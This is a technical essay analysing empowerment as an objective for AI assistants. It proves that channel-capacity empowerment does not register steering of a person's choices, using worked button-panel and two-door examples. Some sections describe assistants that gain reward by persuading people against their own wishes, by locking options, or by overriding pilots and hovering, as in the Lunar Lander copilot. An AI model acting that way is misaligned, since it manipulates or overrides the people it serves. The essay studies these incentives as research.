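# Why channel-capacity empowerment does not register which option a human chooses

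## Empowerment, steering and the four-button test

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions could affect what happens next. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* as a general-purpose drive for artificial agents, and defined it as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings. An agent has high empowerment if it could bring about many distinguishable futures from its current state, and none if all its actions lead to the same result. Later researchers proposed robots and software assistants that raise the empowerment of the person they work for rather than their own.

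An assistant can change what a person's actions lead to, for instance by opening or shutting a door. It can also influence which action she takes, for instance by talking to her. Empowerment measures what her actions could lead to. That leaves open whether an assistant could keep her empowerment high while in effect choosing which door she walks through, and whether any of the alternative measures does better.

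### Helping without knowing the goal

Most assistive machines try to work out what a person wants and then help her get it. The standard formal version is the assistance game, in which a person and a machine maximise a common reward function that only the person knows, so the machine has to learn it from what she does. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes how this can fail. If the machine's model of human behaviour is wrong, or its list of candidate goals leaves out the real one, it helps with the wrong thing. In the paper's toy example, a robot operates four doors, and the person wants to get through door C, but the robot infers that she wants B. A robot that considered only where she could go would open both B and C. It would not open A, which is too small for her, or D, which leads to the same place as C.

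Du and colleagues also simulated the problem on a grid. A simulated person heads for a goal square that the machine cannot observe, but she is surrounded on all four sides by blocks that only the machine can move. When the machine considered two candidate goals and one of them was right, goal inference got her there in every trial, in 2.57 steps on average. The success rate fell to 55% when the true goal was missing from the pair, and it was 50% when every square on the grid was a candidate. In the failed trials, the inference was wrong or uncertain and the machine put a block on top of the goal. The person then waited next to the block, which gave the machine no new information. A machine that maximised the number of distinct arrangements she and the blocks could end up in succeeded every time, though she needed 4.8 steps on average. The argument for ignoring goals is therefore conditional,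 and Du and colleagues acknowledge that inference works better when the list of candidate goals is short and correct.

Other arguments concern people's goals. Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, note that people may pursue their goals badly, not know them, or change them. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that an assistance game requires that a true utility function exists and that the machine can identify it. Their proposed machine models how a person would act for each goal she might hold, but forms no beliefs about what she actually wants. They suggest, only as a working hypothesis, that such a machine could be useful as well as safe.

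*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models. It trains a coding assistant to write only the code that a language model can easily predict and then stop, so that the programmer makes the next real decision. In a study with 18 participants, people preferred this assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the time and accepted its suggestions 31% more often. The sample is small, and the method uses predictable text as a proxy for low empowerment rather than computing empowerment directly. Still, the study suggests that people like working with an assistant that never asks what they are trying to build.

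People do not always want more options. Myers and colleagues worry about an assistant that protects options too zealously. In their example, a family decides to have a child and afterwards has far fewer choices of holiday; nobody wants an assistant that obstructs the decision for that reason. Steering is a separate problem, because an assistant can influence a person's choice while leaving every option available.

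### Steering

Steering means changing which action a person takes without changing where any action leads. An assistant that talks a person out of using an unlocked door has steered her. Locking the door, or attaching a penalty to walking through it, is not steering even if she goes elsewhere as a result, because it changes where an action leads.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) let people donate anything from none to all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a text conversation. Compared with a neutral control chat, an AI system raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence. The conversations changed how much people gave without changing the amounts they could choose from. About four and a half months later, the researchers could not detect an effect on a new donation.

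Steering is broader than manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *The Ethics of Manipulation*, reports that writers often characterise manipulation as influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly distinguishes influencing someone without her full awareness or understanding from giving her honest arguments, so that she authentically endorses what she comes to believe. Steering includes both kinds of influence. A doctor whose good advice changes a patient's mind has steered the patient. This is a drawback of the definition, because a score that dropped in response to all steering would also drop in response to good advice.

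One can check for steering without first settling what manipulation is, which may be hard to settle. The forum essay *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* reviews attempts to define manipulation and related concepts exactly, and concludes that none offers much of a path forward on the alignment problem its author is working on. Identifying steering requires knowing only where each action leads and how often the person takes it, before and after the assistant acts.

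### Channel, mutual information and capacity on a panel of four buttons

A person stands in front of a panel with four buttons, A, B, C and D, and presses one of them once. Each button leads with certainty to a different outcome, labeled with the same letter. On each occasion, there is a 0.7 probability that she wants outcome A and a 0.1 probability for each of the others, and she presses the button for the outcome she wants. An assistant in the room can talk to her or rewire the panel.

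The *channel* is the table of probabilities $p(y \mid x)$ that says what each action $x$ leads to. For the panel,

$$p(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if outcome } y \text{ matches button } x \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

which is a four-by-four table with ones down the diagonal. What she wants appears nowhere in it.

What the assistant does can appear in it. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, write the human's channel with the assistant's action averaged out:

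$$p_{\pi_r}(s' \mid s, a_h) = \sum_{a_r} \pi_r(a_r \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a_h, a_r).$$

Here $a_h$ is the person's action, $\pi_r(a_r \mid s)$ is the probability that the assistant takes action $a_r$ in situation $s$, and $P$ gives the probability of the next situation $s'$ after both have acted. If the assistant secretly swapped the wires behind C and D on a random half of all occasions, buttons C and D would each lead to outcome C half the time and outcome D half the time. The person faces these averaged probabilities whatever the wiring is on a given day.

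*Mutual information* is the number of bits that the outcome carries, on average, about the action. It needs a distribution $p(x)$ over actions as well as a channel:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x)\, p(y \mid x) \log_2 \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\sum_{x'} p(x')\, p(y \mid x')}.$$

The fraction compares how likely an outcome is once one knows the button with how likely it is if one does not. On a dead panel, where outcomes come up at random whatever she presses, the fraction is always 1, its logarithm is 0, and the outcome carries no information. On the working panel the numerator is 1 for every press that occurs, and the denominator is just how often she presses that button. With her own habits the sum comes to

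$$0.7 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.7} + 3 \times 0.1 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.1} \approx 0.360 + 0.997 = 1.357 \text{ bits.}$$

An observer who sees only the outcome knows for certain which button she pressed. But he could have guessed A beforehand and been right seven times in ten, so on average he learns less than the 2 bits he would learn from a person who pressed all four buttons equally often.

*Channel capacity* is the largest mutual information that any distribution over actions can produce:

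$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y).$$

Empowerment doesn't depend on how often the person actually presses each button, because it is the maximum mutual information between presses and outcomes over all possible distributions of presses. On the working panel, each outcome identifies its button, so mutual information equals the entropy of the presses, a measure of how unpredictable they are. With four buttons, entropy is highest when each has probability 1/4, which gives $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. Her empowerment is therefore 2 bits, while her actual presses carry 1.357 bits.

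Pressing every button equally often does not always achieve the channel capacity. On the panel with the secretly swapped wires, it yields 1.5 bits. Pressing A one third of the time, B one third, and C and D one third between them yields $\log_2 3 \approx 1.585$ bits, which is that panel's capacity. The search selects this distribution because C and D now do the same thing, and it would select it for any person at the panel. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues state explicitly that the maximising behaviour is a device for scoring the situation and does not model what the human will do.

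### Three interventions and one question

Three things determine what happens at the panel: what she wants, the rule by which her wants lead to a press, and the wiring. If $p(g)$ is the probability that she wants outcome $g$, and $\pi(x \mid g)$ is the probability that she presses $x$ when she wants $g$, then she presses button $x$ with probability

$$p(x) = \sum_{g} p(g)\, \pi(x \mid g).$$

Each intervention below changes one of the three and holds the other two fixed. The assistant carries it out before she presses.

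In the *goal change*, the assistant alters what she wants. The probabilities become 0.1 for A, 0.7 for B, and 0.1 each for C and D. She still presses the matching button, so she still gets whatever she wants, which is now usually B. The four numbers are deliberately the same as before in a different order, so that her favourite option changes but her overall predictability does not.

In the *link cut*, she presses B whatever she wants, as if obeying an instruction without thinking. The probabilities of her wanting each outcome are unchanged, with A still the most likely at 0.7. She gets what she wants only when she happens to want B, which is one time in ten.

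*Option removal* is the comparison case, and it is not steering. The assistant rewires the panel so that buttons C and D lead to outcome A. Her wants and her pressing rule stay fixed, so she still presses C when she wants outcome C, even though no button leads to it. She gets what she wants eight times in ten.

| | Probability that she wants A, B, C, D | Button she presses | Outcomes of buttons A, B, C, D |
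|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | the matching one | A, B, C, D |
| Goal change | 0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 | the matching one | A, B, C, D |
| Link cut | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | always B | A, B, C, D |
| Option removal | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | the matching one | A, B, A, A |

For each measure, we check whether an intervention raises the score, lowers it or leaves it unchanged. The direction matters because researchers have proposed several of these measures as objectives for an assistant to maximise. Such an assistant has a reason to hold back if intervening lowers the score and a reason to intervene if intervening raises it. If the score doesn't change, the assistant has no reason either way, and any small side benefit could lead it to intervene.

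Removing options tests whether a measure responds to lost options. Without this test, a score that does not change under steering might be one that never changes.

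## Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv: empowerment as channel capacity

Klyubin and colleagues designed empowerment for an agent that has no task. They noticed that people and states strive for money and power, that high status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and that players of Reversi and Othello look for positions that leave them many moves. They argued that all of these show a preference for situations in which one could do many different things if one wanted to. An agent without a task can follow the same rule, so its designer doesn't have to write a new utility function for every body and every job. In the 2005 paper, there is no assistant, and the agent scores its own situation and moves to wherever the score is higher.

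### Sequences of actions

On the four-button panel, the person acts once. Klyubin and colleagues let the agent act for $n$ steps and then take one reading from its sensor. Their *n-step empowerment* is the capacity of the channel from the whole sequence of actions to that final reading:

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a_t,\dots,a_{t+n-1})} I(A_t,\dots,A_{t+n-1};\, S_{t+n}).$$

Here $A_t$ is the action at time $t$ and $S_{t+n}$ is the sensor reading $n$ steps later. Each sequence of actions counts as one option, as a single button does on the panel. If the person could press twice, the table would have sixteen rows, one for each pair of presses.

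Their first example is an agent on an infinite square grid. It can step in any of the four directions or stand still, its actions always work, and its sensor reports its exact position. After $n$ steps it can be on any square up to $n$ moves away. One square is at distance zero and $4k$ squares are at distance $k$, so the number of squares within reach is

$$1 + 4(1 + 2 + \dots + n) = 2n^2 + 2n + 1.$$

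When nothing is random, capacity is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable results. Empowerment on the grid is therefore $\log_2(2n^2+2n+1)$ bits for $n$ steps, or 2.32 bits for one step, 3.70 for two, and 5.93 for five, which put 61 squares within reach. The agent has 3,125 possible sequences of five actions, but nearly all of them end on a square that some other sequence also reaches, and these duplicates do not increase capacity.

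Suppose the agent walks north at every step. It always ends on the same square, so an observer who knows its habits learns nothing from its final position. Its empowerment is still 5.93 bits, because it could have gone to any of the other sixty squares. Klyubin and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment, which is how much the agent could do in principle, is "in general different from the actual change the agent inflicts". *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) also describes empowerment as a potential, which measures the options an organism has available and can see.

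The score does respond to changes in the world. When Klyubin and colleagues put an immovable box on the grid, it blocked some paths, and five-step empowerment next to it fell to as little as 5.86 bits. A box that the agent could push raised empowerment to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could choose the box's final position as well as its own. But if the sensor did not register the pushable box, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere. Somebody has to choose what counts as an outcome before computing the score, and this choice affects what the score can detect.

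### Why steering leaves the score unchanged

The proof needs only the definitions of mutual information, capacity and steering.

1. Write $W$ for the channel, the table of probabilities $p(y \mid x)$, and $q$ for any distribution over actions. Mutual information depends on these two things and on nothing else, so we can write it as $I(q, W)$.
2. Capacity is $C(W) = \max_q I(q, W)$, where $q$ ranges over every distribution on the available actions. The person's actual distribution, $p(x)$, is one of the candidates and has no special status among them. Once the maximum has been taken, only $W$ remains in the formula.
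3. Steering replaces $p(x)$ with some other distribution $p'(x)$. By definition, it leaves $W$ and the list of available actions as they were.
4. The search for the maximum therefore runs over the same candidates with the same function before and after the steering, and returns the same number.

The same argument covers $n$ steps if "action" means "sequence of actions". Most of it is already in the 2005 paper, where Klyubin and colleagues point out that mutual information depends on both $p(x)$ and $p(y \mid x)$, but capacity depends only on $p(y \mid x)$. According to a technical note in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), empowerment likewise depends on the state, the dynamics of the environment and the set of actions, but not on the policy.

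The result is exact, however strong the steering is and whether or not it is honest. If the assistant falsely tells the person that button B leads to outcome A and button A to outcome B, she will usually press B and get something she didn't want. Her empowerment is unchanged because each button still leads to the same outcome as before.

The three interventions on the panel give these scores:

| | Distinguishable outcomes | Empowerment | How often she gets what she wants |
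|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4 | 2 bits | always |
| Goal change | 4 | 2 bits | always |
| Link cut | 4 | 2 bits | 10% of the time |
| Option removal | 2 | 1 bit | 80% of the time |

After the option removal, a hypothetical user does best by pressing B half the time and dividing the other half in any way among the other three buttons, which all lead to outcome A. This yields $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit, so the measure does respond to lost options. An assistant that ranked the interventions by her empowerment would prefer the link cut to the option removal, although the link cut is much worse for her by her own standards.

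### The same result with unreliable buttons

When every button works perfectly, the score reduces to counting outcomes, but it ignores steering even when the buttons are unreliable. Suppose a panel has two buttons, each of which leads to its own outcome 90% of the time and to the other button's outcome 10% of the time. Counting outcomes no longer gives the score, since either button can produce either outcome.

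Let $h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ be the entropy of an event with probability $p$. Whichever button she presses, $h(0.1) \approx 0.469$ bits of uncertainty about the outcome remain. Mutual information is the entropy of the outcome minus this remainder. The entropy of the outcome is at most 1 bit, and it reaches 1 bit when she presses each button half the time. The capacity is therefore

$$C = 1 - h(0.1) \approx 0.531 \text{ bits.}$$

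Suppose that she did press each button half the time, until the assistant talked her into pressing the first one 95% of the time. The first outcome now comes up with probability $0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.86$, and the realised mutual information is

$$h(0.86) - h(0.1) \approx 0.584 - 0.469 = 0.115 \text{ bits.}$$

It has lost more than three quarters of its value, while the capacity is still 0.531 bits.

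For noisy channels in general, researchers find the capacity with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which starts from some distribution over actions and improves it step by step. Its only other input is the table. It converges to the same capacity even if it starts from the person's own habits, as long as these give every button some chance. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the information a person's real behaviour generates can never exceed the capacity, because her real behaviour is one of the candidates in the maximisation. But steering can reduce that information below the capacity, even to zero.

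### Threats

The proof is about steering, so it doesn't cover threats. Suppose the assistant announces that it will fine the person whenever she presses B, and keeps its word. Button B now leads to "B plus a fine", so the channel has changed.

Her empowerment is still 2 bits, because the four buttons still lead to four different outcomes. Mutual information depends on whether the outcomes can be told apart, not on whether anyone would want them. If the assistant instead fined A, C and D heavily enough, she would press B nearly every time, and the score would still be 2 bits. Collecting the fine only on some occasions, chosen at random, would not change the score either, because "B" and "B plus a fine" can both come only from button B. Bribes leave the score unchanged for the same reason. If the description of an outcome had left out fines, as Klyubin and colleagues left the box out of the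 sensor, the table would not have changed at all.

A threat does lower empowerment when carrying it out takes away later options. Klyubin and colleagues discuss a predator in a maze, and suggest treating all actions as having the same effect once the agent is dead. The panel gives a milder example. If the person presses twice and the outcome is the pair of results, she has 16 possible outcomes, or 4 bits. If the assistant disables the panel whenever her first press is B, the four sequences that begin with B all end in the same way, which leaves 13 outcomes and $\log_2 13 \approx 3.70$ bits. Empowerment falls only because she can no longer make a second press after B. It would fall by the same amount if she had never intended to press B and nobody had been coerced.

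### Letting her react to events

In $n$-step empowerment, the agent commits to a whole sequence of actions in advance, which information theorists would call *open-loop*. People adjust to what they observe, so one question is whether a *closed-loop* definition, which lets them do so, would also capture how a person reacts to an assistant.

Closed-loop versions exist for good reasons. The survey *Empowerment* (2013) notes that most work up to then was open-loop, and credits Philippe Capdepuy with an example in which feedback increases empowerment. Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, give a fuller treatment. They define *process empowerment* as

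$$\mathfrak{E}_{PR}(s_0) = \max_{\{\pi(a_t \mid a_0^{t-1},\, s_0^{t})\}} I(S_{T+1};\, S_1^{T}, A_0^{T} \mid s_0),$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state, $A_0^T$ is the series of actions, $S_1^T$ is the series of states along the way and $S_{T+1}$ is the final state. The maximum now runs over policies, which may choose each action in the light of everything that has happened so far.

Tiomkin and colleagues' main demonstration is a grid world called Windy Bridge. A narrow bridge, three steps long, leads over deadly water to a large open area, and wind sometimes blows the agent to a random neighbouring square. An agent that follows a fixed sequence of actions often ends up in the water. Open-loop empowerment therefore falls as the agent approaches the middle of the bridge, and an agent that moves towards higher open-loop empowerment stays on the near side. An agent that can correct its course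 after each gust has a much better chance of getting across. Process empowerment, the closed-loop version, includes the effect of these corrections and rises steadily along the bridge. The two scores were identical without wind, and the gap between them widened as the wind got stronger. In a noisy world, process empowerment is a better estimate of what an agent could achieve.

Closed-loop empowerment is still an estimate of what she could achieve. Tiomkin and colleagues distinguish the action an agent takes from the "probing" sequences used to compute the score, and emphasise that the agent never carries out the probing sequences. Suppose that the assistant tells the person at the panel to press B, and that she always does as she is told. A closed-loop definition can treat the instruction as an event to which she may react. The maximisation then covers policies that obey, defy or ignore the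 instruction. Ignoring it and pressing each button a quarter of the time yields 2 bits, the same as if the assistant had said nothing. The calculation does not use the fact that she always obeys. The proof still holds if we replace "distribution over actions" with "policy" and read $W$ as the rules by which each state follows from earlier states and actions.

Process empowerment includes some influence that does not come from the agent, because it counts the states along the way as part of the input. If a coin lands where the agent can see it and stays there until the end, the coin adds one bit to the score even though the agent did not affect how it fell. Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that their measure includes noise from the process, and chose this form because a variant of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm can compute it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues instead use *directed information*. At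 each step, this measures how much the actions so far reveal about the next state beyond what the earlier states reveal, so the coin adds nothing. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) also starts from directed information. Steering does not change the directed-information version either, since it is also a maximum over policies that the person might follow.

### Reasons for taking the maximum

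One reason to take the maximum is that it removes the need for a model of the person. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, point out that the calculation needs only a model of how actions in the current state affect later sensor readings. An assistant can therefore compute a person's empowerment without a list of her possible goals or a theory of her mistakes, the parts of goal inference that go wrong.

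The maximum also gives an assistant no reason to make her behave more randomly. On the working panel her presses carry 1.357 bits. An assistant rewarded for this realised figure could raise it to 2 bits by getting her to press all four buttons equally often, whatever she wanted, and she would get what she wanted only a quarter of the time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe maximising this kind of information and pursuing a goal as opposite activities, because maximising the information calls for randomness, which pursuing a goal tends to eliminate. Capacity is already 2 bits on this panel, so making her presses more random cannot raise it. It also stays at 2 bits if she tries all four buttons, finds that she likes A best and presses only A from then on.

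Klyubin and colleagues designed the measure for an agent scoring its own situation. Leaving out actual behaviour has another advantage in that setting, because the agent can score a state before it has any policy. The omission is also harmless there, since there is no second party whose influence the score could miss. It becomes a problem only when an assistant uses the score on somebody else's behalf.

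These advantages and the failure to register steering both result from leaving $p(x)$ out. The proof applies to any score that depends only on the channel. A measure that registers steering must therefore also depend on something about the person, such as what she does, what she wants or how she would act if she wanted something else. Whoever uses the measure has to find this out and may get it wrong.

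### Where the result stops applying

The proof assumes that the assistant changes only her choice, but a conversation can also change the channel. If the assistant talks her into giving away the key to a door, her empowerment drops because she can no longer open the door. Persuasion can also alter how other people will respond to her, and they are part of the channel, as is the assistant. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* extends the measure to continuous systems with several agents and finds that interacting with an agent whose behaviour one cannot predict accurately lowers one's empowerment. An erratic assistant may therefore reduce her empowerment, while one that reliably talks her into pressing B does not.

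Empowerment also depends on where an action begins. Suppose the assistant tires her out, so that on a perfectly wired two-button panel she hits the wrong button 10% of the time. If the action is the press itself, her empowerment is still 1 bit. If the action is the attempt to press a particular button, the fatigue is part of the channel and her empowerment is 0.531 bits. The same choice affects the link cut. On the panel, we counted the press as the action. If we had counted her decision instead, and something other than her decision had moved her hand to B every time, all four decisions would have led to outcome B and her empowerment would have been zero.

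Some versions of empowerment depend on what the agent knows. Salge and colleagues give the example of an agent on an infinite grid that can move in four directions. If it knows where it is, its empowerment is 2 bits. If it has no idea, it cannot predict the result of any move, and its empowerment is zero. One could similarly compute the person's empowerment from the table she believes is correct. An assistant that left her with no idea which button did what would then reduce the score to zero, but a lie she believed would not lower it. If she believes that A leads to B and B leads to A, that table still has four distinguishable outcomes, so its capacity is 2 bits.

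An assistant that has to learn the channel by watching her faces a practical difficulty as well. Salge and colleagues give a formula for how many different outcomes one can expect to see in $m$ tries, when outcome $s$ has probability $p(s)$ on each try and there are $|S|$ outcomes in all:

$$|S| - \sum_{s} (1 - p(s))^m.$$

They use it for an agent that tries out actions at random in a model of the world. With the person's original habits, ten presses would produce an average of 2.95 of the four outcomes, both before and after the goal change. After the link cut, all ten would produce B. If the assistant assumed that she could reach only the outcomes it had seen, it would estimate her empowerment as zero. The true value would still be 2 bits, so the estimate would reveal the steering only because it was wrong.

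The result applies to the empowerment score of a single situation, but an average over many situations can change because steering affects which situations a person gets into. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* computes such an average for a lattice of sites that can each flip between two states. A site has 1 bit of empowerment if its neighbours lean one way and none if they are evenly balanced, so the average depends on how often each case occurs.

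Finally, the maximum has to run over every distribution on the available actions. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* defines empowerment with an explicit set of candidate distributions, and someone could restrict that set to behaviour realistic for a particular person. Suppose we admitted only distributions in which she presses A at least half the time. The best of these gives A a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/6 each, and the score on the working panel is 1.79 bits. After the link cut, the only realistic behaviour is to press B, and the score is zero. The tighter the restriction, the more the score depends on her habits. If the set contains only her actual behaviour, the score is the mutual information between her actual presses and their outcomes.

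## Du et al.: an assistant rewarded for empowerment over time

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed that robots should act to keep people's empowerment high. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws require a robot, in order of priority, to protect people from harm, obey them, and preserve itself. A robot cannot apply these laws without understanding words like "harm", whose exact meaning people dispute even in court. Salge and Polani replaced each law with a channel capacity that roughly corresponds to it. They replaced the first law with the person's own empowerment. They replaced the second with the capacity of the channel from her actions to the robot's sensors, which is high if the robot stays where she can affect it and reacts to her consistently. They replaced the third with the robot's empowerment.

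In one of their simulations, a laser beam stops a person from getting past. The robot can block the beam with its body without being harmed. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot does this, because she can then walk past, and it is low when the robot stands right beside her and obstructs her movement. A robot that maximises her empowerment therefore shields her and otherwise keeps its distance, even without being given a definition of harm or obstruction.

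Salge and Polani give the example of an agent at the edge of a cliff. The agent may prefer to stand there because it can either jump or walk away. But if the fall would break it, or if climbing back up would be slow, it never jumps. A robot that applied the same rule to a person would score her high while she stood at the edge and low after she jumped. Many ordinary decisions are like the jump in that they are hard to reverse.

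They also warn that the time horizon, the number of steps over which the robot computes the effects of actions, can be too short. A short horizon is enough for the robot to stop someone from falling into a pit, but not for it to recognise the value of something like an environmental law, which restricts people now to prevent damage later.

### A bonus for spread-out futures

Du and colleagues used human empowerment to train assistants by reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries out actions and comes to favour those that lead to more reward. At each step, their assistant receives

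$$R(s_a, s_h) = R_{\text{original}}(s_a, s_h) + c_{\text{emp}} \cdot \mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}(s_h),$$

where $s_a$ and $s_h$ are the states of the assistant and the human. The first term covers anything the assistant should do regardless of the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions. The second is the assistant's estimate of her empowerment, multiplied by a weight $c_{\text{emp}}$ that the designer chooses. Training maximises the expected sum of these rewards over time, $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t R]$. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less.

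Computing a channel capacity at every step would take too long with a live user waiting, so Du and colleagues used a proxy. They simulated several random sequences of actions from the current state and took the variance of the final states. For a swinging pendulum, the proxy peaked at the upright position, as true empowerment does. It was less accurate in their grid world, where blocks trapped a simulated person in a corner. An assistant that counted distinct end states always got her to her goal, in 5.24 steps on average. With the proxy, she needed 8.79 steps on average, and she reached the goal in only 99% of trials because the assistant occasionally put a block on it.

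Du and colleagues then tested the proxy on people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags. A software copilot had data on the craft and the player's last 20 inputs, but not on the flags. It replaced an input only if it rated the best alternative higher by more than a set margin. The bonus was the variance of the craft's final position over ten random sequences. Its weight was 0.001, which had worked best with simulated pilots among the weights tried, from 0.00001 to 10.

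Twenty people aged 21 to 49 each practised for 25 episodes, then played 50 episodes with each of two copilots, one trained with the bonus and one without. Du and colleagues balanced the order and did not tell participants how the copilots differed. Both copilots had already trained for 500 episodes with a simulated pilot that tended to repeat its last action, and both kept learning during play. Participants landed successfully in 33% of episodes with the copilot trained with the bonus and 17% with the other (p < 0.0001).

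In the survey, participants agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55 on a seven-point scale). This was the only difference in ratings that remained significant after correcting for the number of questions. Participants also rated their control over the craft higher with the bonus (4.7 against 3.6), but this difference was not significant after the correction. Their comments suggest that the bonus made the craft steadier but gave them less control over the side thrusters. The study therefore gives good evidence that the copilot helped people land, but much weaker evidence that it made them feel more in control.

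### The proxy on the four-button panel

Like Tiomkin and colleagues, Du and colleagues note that the probing distribution "never generates the behavior directly". The random sequences in the proxy don't either. The proxy contains no maximum, so the proof for capacity doesn't apply to it exactly as written. But the proxy still doesn't depend on how often the person takes each action, because the simulation chooses the actions at random.

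To compute the proxy for the four-button panel, we have to give the outcomes positions. Suppose that outcomes A, B, C and D lie 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres along a rail. If the simulation presses every button equally often, the variance is

$$\frac{(1-2.5)^2 + (2-2.5)^2 + (3-2.5)^2 + (4-2.5)^2}{4} = 1.25.$$

The variance is still 1.25 after the goal change and after the link cut, because the simulated presses and their outcomes have not changed. After the option removal, the buttons lead to positions 1, 2, 1 and 1, and the variance falls to 0.1875. With only ten simulated presses, the estimate would vary by chance, but not with the person's habits. Like capacity, the proxy therefore falls when options are lost but does not change with steering.

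The variance proxy also has two faults that capacity lacks. Moving outcome D from 4 metres to 10 would raise the variance tenfold, to 12.5, without giving her another option. On a dead panel, whose outcomes are random, the variance is still 1.25 although her empowerment is zero. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy assumes noise is small and the same everywhere.

### Two doors

So far, each score has described a single situation. The reward in AvE adds up the scores of the situations that occur, and the person's choices help determine which ones do. Du and colleagues treat the effects of her actions as part of the environment in which the assistant learns. The assistant can therefore discover by trial and error, without modeling her reasons, that some of its actions make her more likely to reach high-scoring states. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note in passing that summing over visited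 states can change the score of an assistant's policy, although their comparisons use one fixed state.

Suppose a person stands in a hall with two doors. Door 1 leads to a room with one exit. Door 2 leads to a room with eight exits, each to a different place. She has to move on at every step. Her one-step empowerment is 1 bit in the hall, $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits in the first room and $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits in the second. If she chooses door 2 with probability $q$, the expected total over two steps is

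$$1 + (1-q) \times 0 + q \times 3 = 1 + 3q \text{ bits.}$$

Left alone, she chooses door 2 one time in five, and the total is 1.6 bits. If the assistant persuades her to choose it nine times in ten, the total rises to 3.7 bits. The assistant has steered her without changing where either door leads, so her empowerment in the hall is still 1 bit. An assistant that maximises the total therefore gains 2.1 bits by persuading her, while one that maximises only the hall's score gains nothing.

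More generally, if there are $a$ exits behind door 1 and $b$ behind door 2, the total rises by $\log_2(b/a)$ bits as $q$ goes from 0 to 1. The assistant therefore has a reason to influence her unless the two rooms have the same number of exits. Discounting later rewards changes the total to $1 + 3\gamma q$, which weakens the incentive but removes it only if the assistant ignores the second step ($\gamma = 0$).

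She may have good reasons for choosing door 1, such as friends having dinner there. Suppose that before the assistant spoke to her, she always went to the room she wanted, and that its persuasion changes what she does but not what she wants. She then gets the room she wanted at most 30% of the time, because she wants door 2 only 20% of the time and still goes through door 1 only 10% of the time.

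This incentive comes from summing empowerment over time, not from looking further ahead. Her two-step empowerment, computed once in the hall, also covers two steps, but it is $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits whatever $q$ is, because she can reach one final place through door 1 and eight through door 2. The table compares the two scoring methods for four actions the assistant might take.

| What the assistant does | Sum over visited states | Two-step empowerment in the hall |
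|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone ($q = 0.2$) | 1.6 bits | 3.17 bits |
| Persuades her to prefer door 2 ($q = 0.9$) | 3.7 bits | 3.17 bits |
| Locks door 1 | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Adds seven exits to the room behind door 1 | 4 bits | 4 bits |

Locking door 1 leaves her with one option in the hall, which contributes 0 bits, but she then always reaches the room with eight exits. The sum is 1.4 bits higher than if the assistant had left it unlocked. So an assistant that maximises the sum may gain by removing an option, even though this lowers two-step empowerment. Locking the door lowers the sum only if she would otherwise have chosen door 2 more than two thirds of the time.

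An assistant can have a reason to steer her even if its reward doesn't sum empowerment over time, as long as it scores the state that follows her move. Salge and Polani describe agents that choose the action with the highest average empowerment in the next state. For an assistant in the hall, that average is $3q$, so persuading her raises it from 0.6 to 2.7 bits. To avoid this, a designer would have to score only the state after the assistant acts and before she moves.

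Something similar happened in Lunar Lander. When Du and colleagues set the weight on the bonus too high, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover, and could prevent landing altogether. They attribute this to excessive emphasis on stability. The two-door calculation suggests why this would keep the craft in the air. A flying craft can reach many more positions than a landed one, so the copilot collects more of the bonus by staying up. The copilot kept the craft up by taking over the controls, which is closer to locking door 1 than to persuading the human. None of the experiments in AvE gave the assistant a way to persuade anyone.

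### Whether options are a good stand-in for what people want

The survey *Empowerment* had already warned that a machine that maximises empowerment will not seek out a goal state with low empowerment. Jacob Cannell argues in the forum post *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that this matters little in the long run. He starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that plans for very different final goals tend to begin by acquiring knowledge, wealth, health and influence. The further ahead one plans, he argues, the more the best plans for different goals coincide. An assistant that raises a person's empowerment would then do roughly what she would do for herself if she were patient enough, and it wouldn't need a detailed model of her values. He adds that the values that differ most from empowerment are also the most likely to change, so a machine that fixed them in place could do great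 damage.

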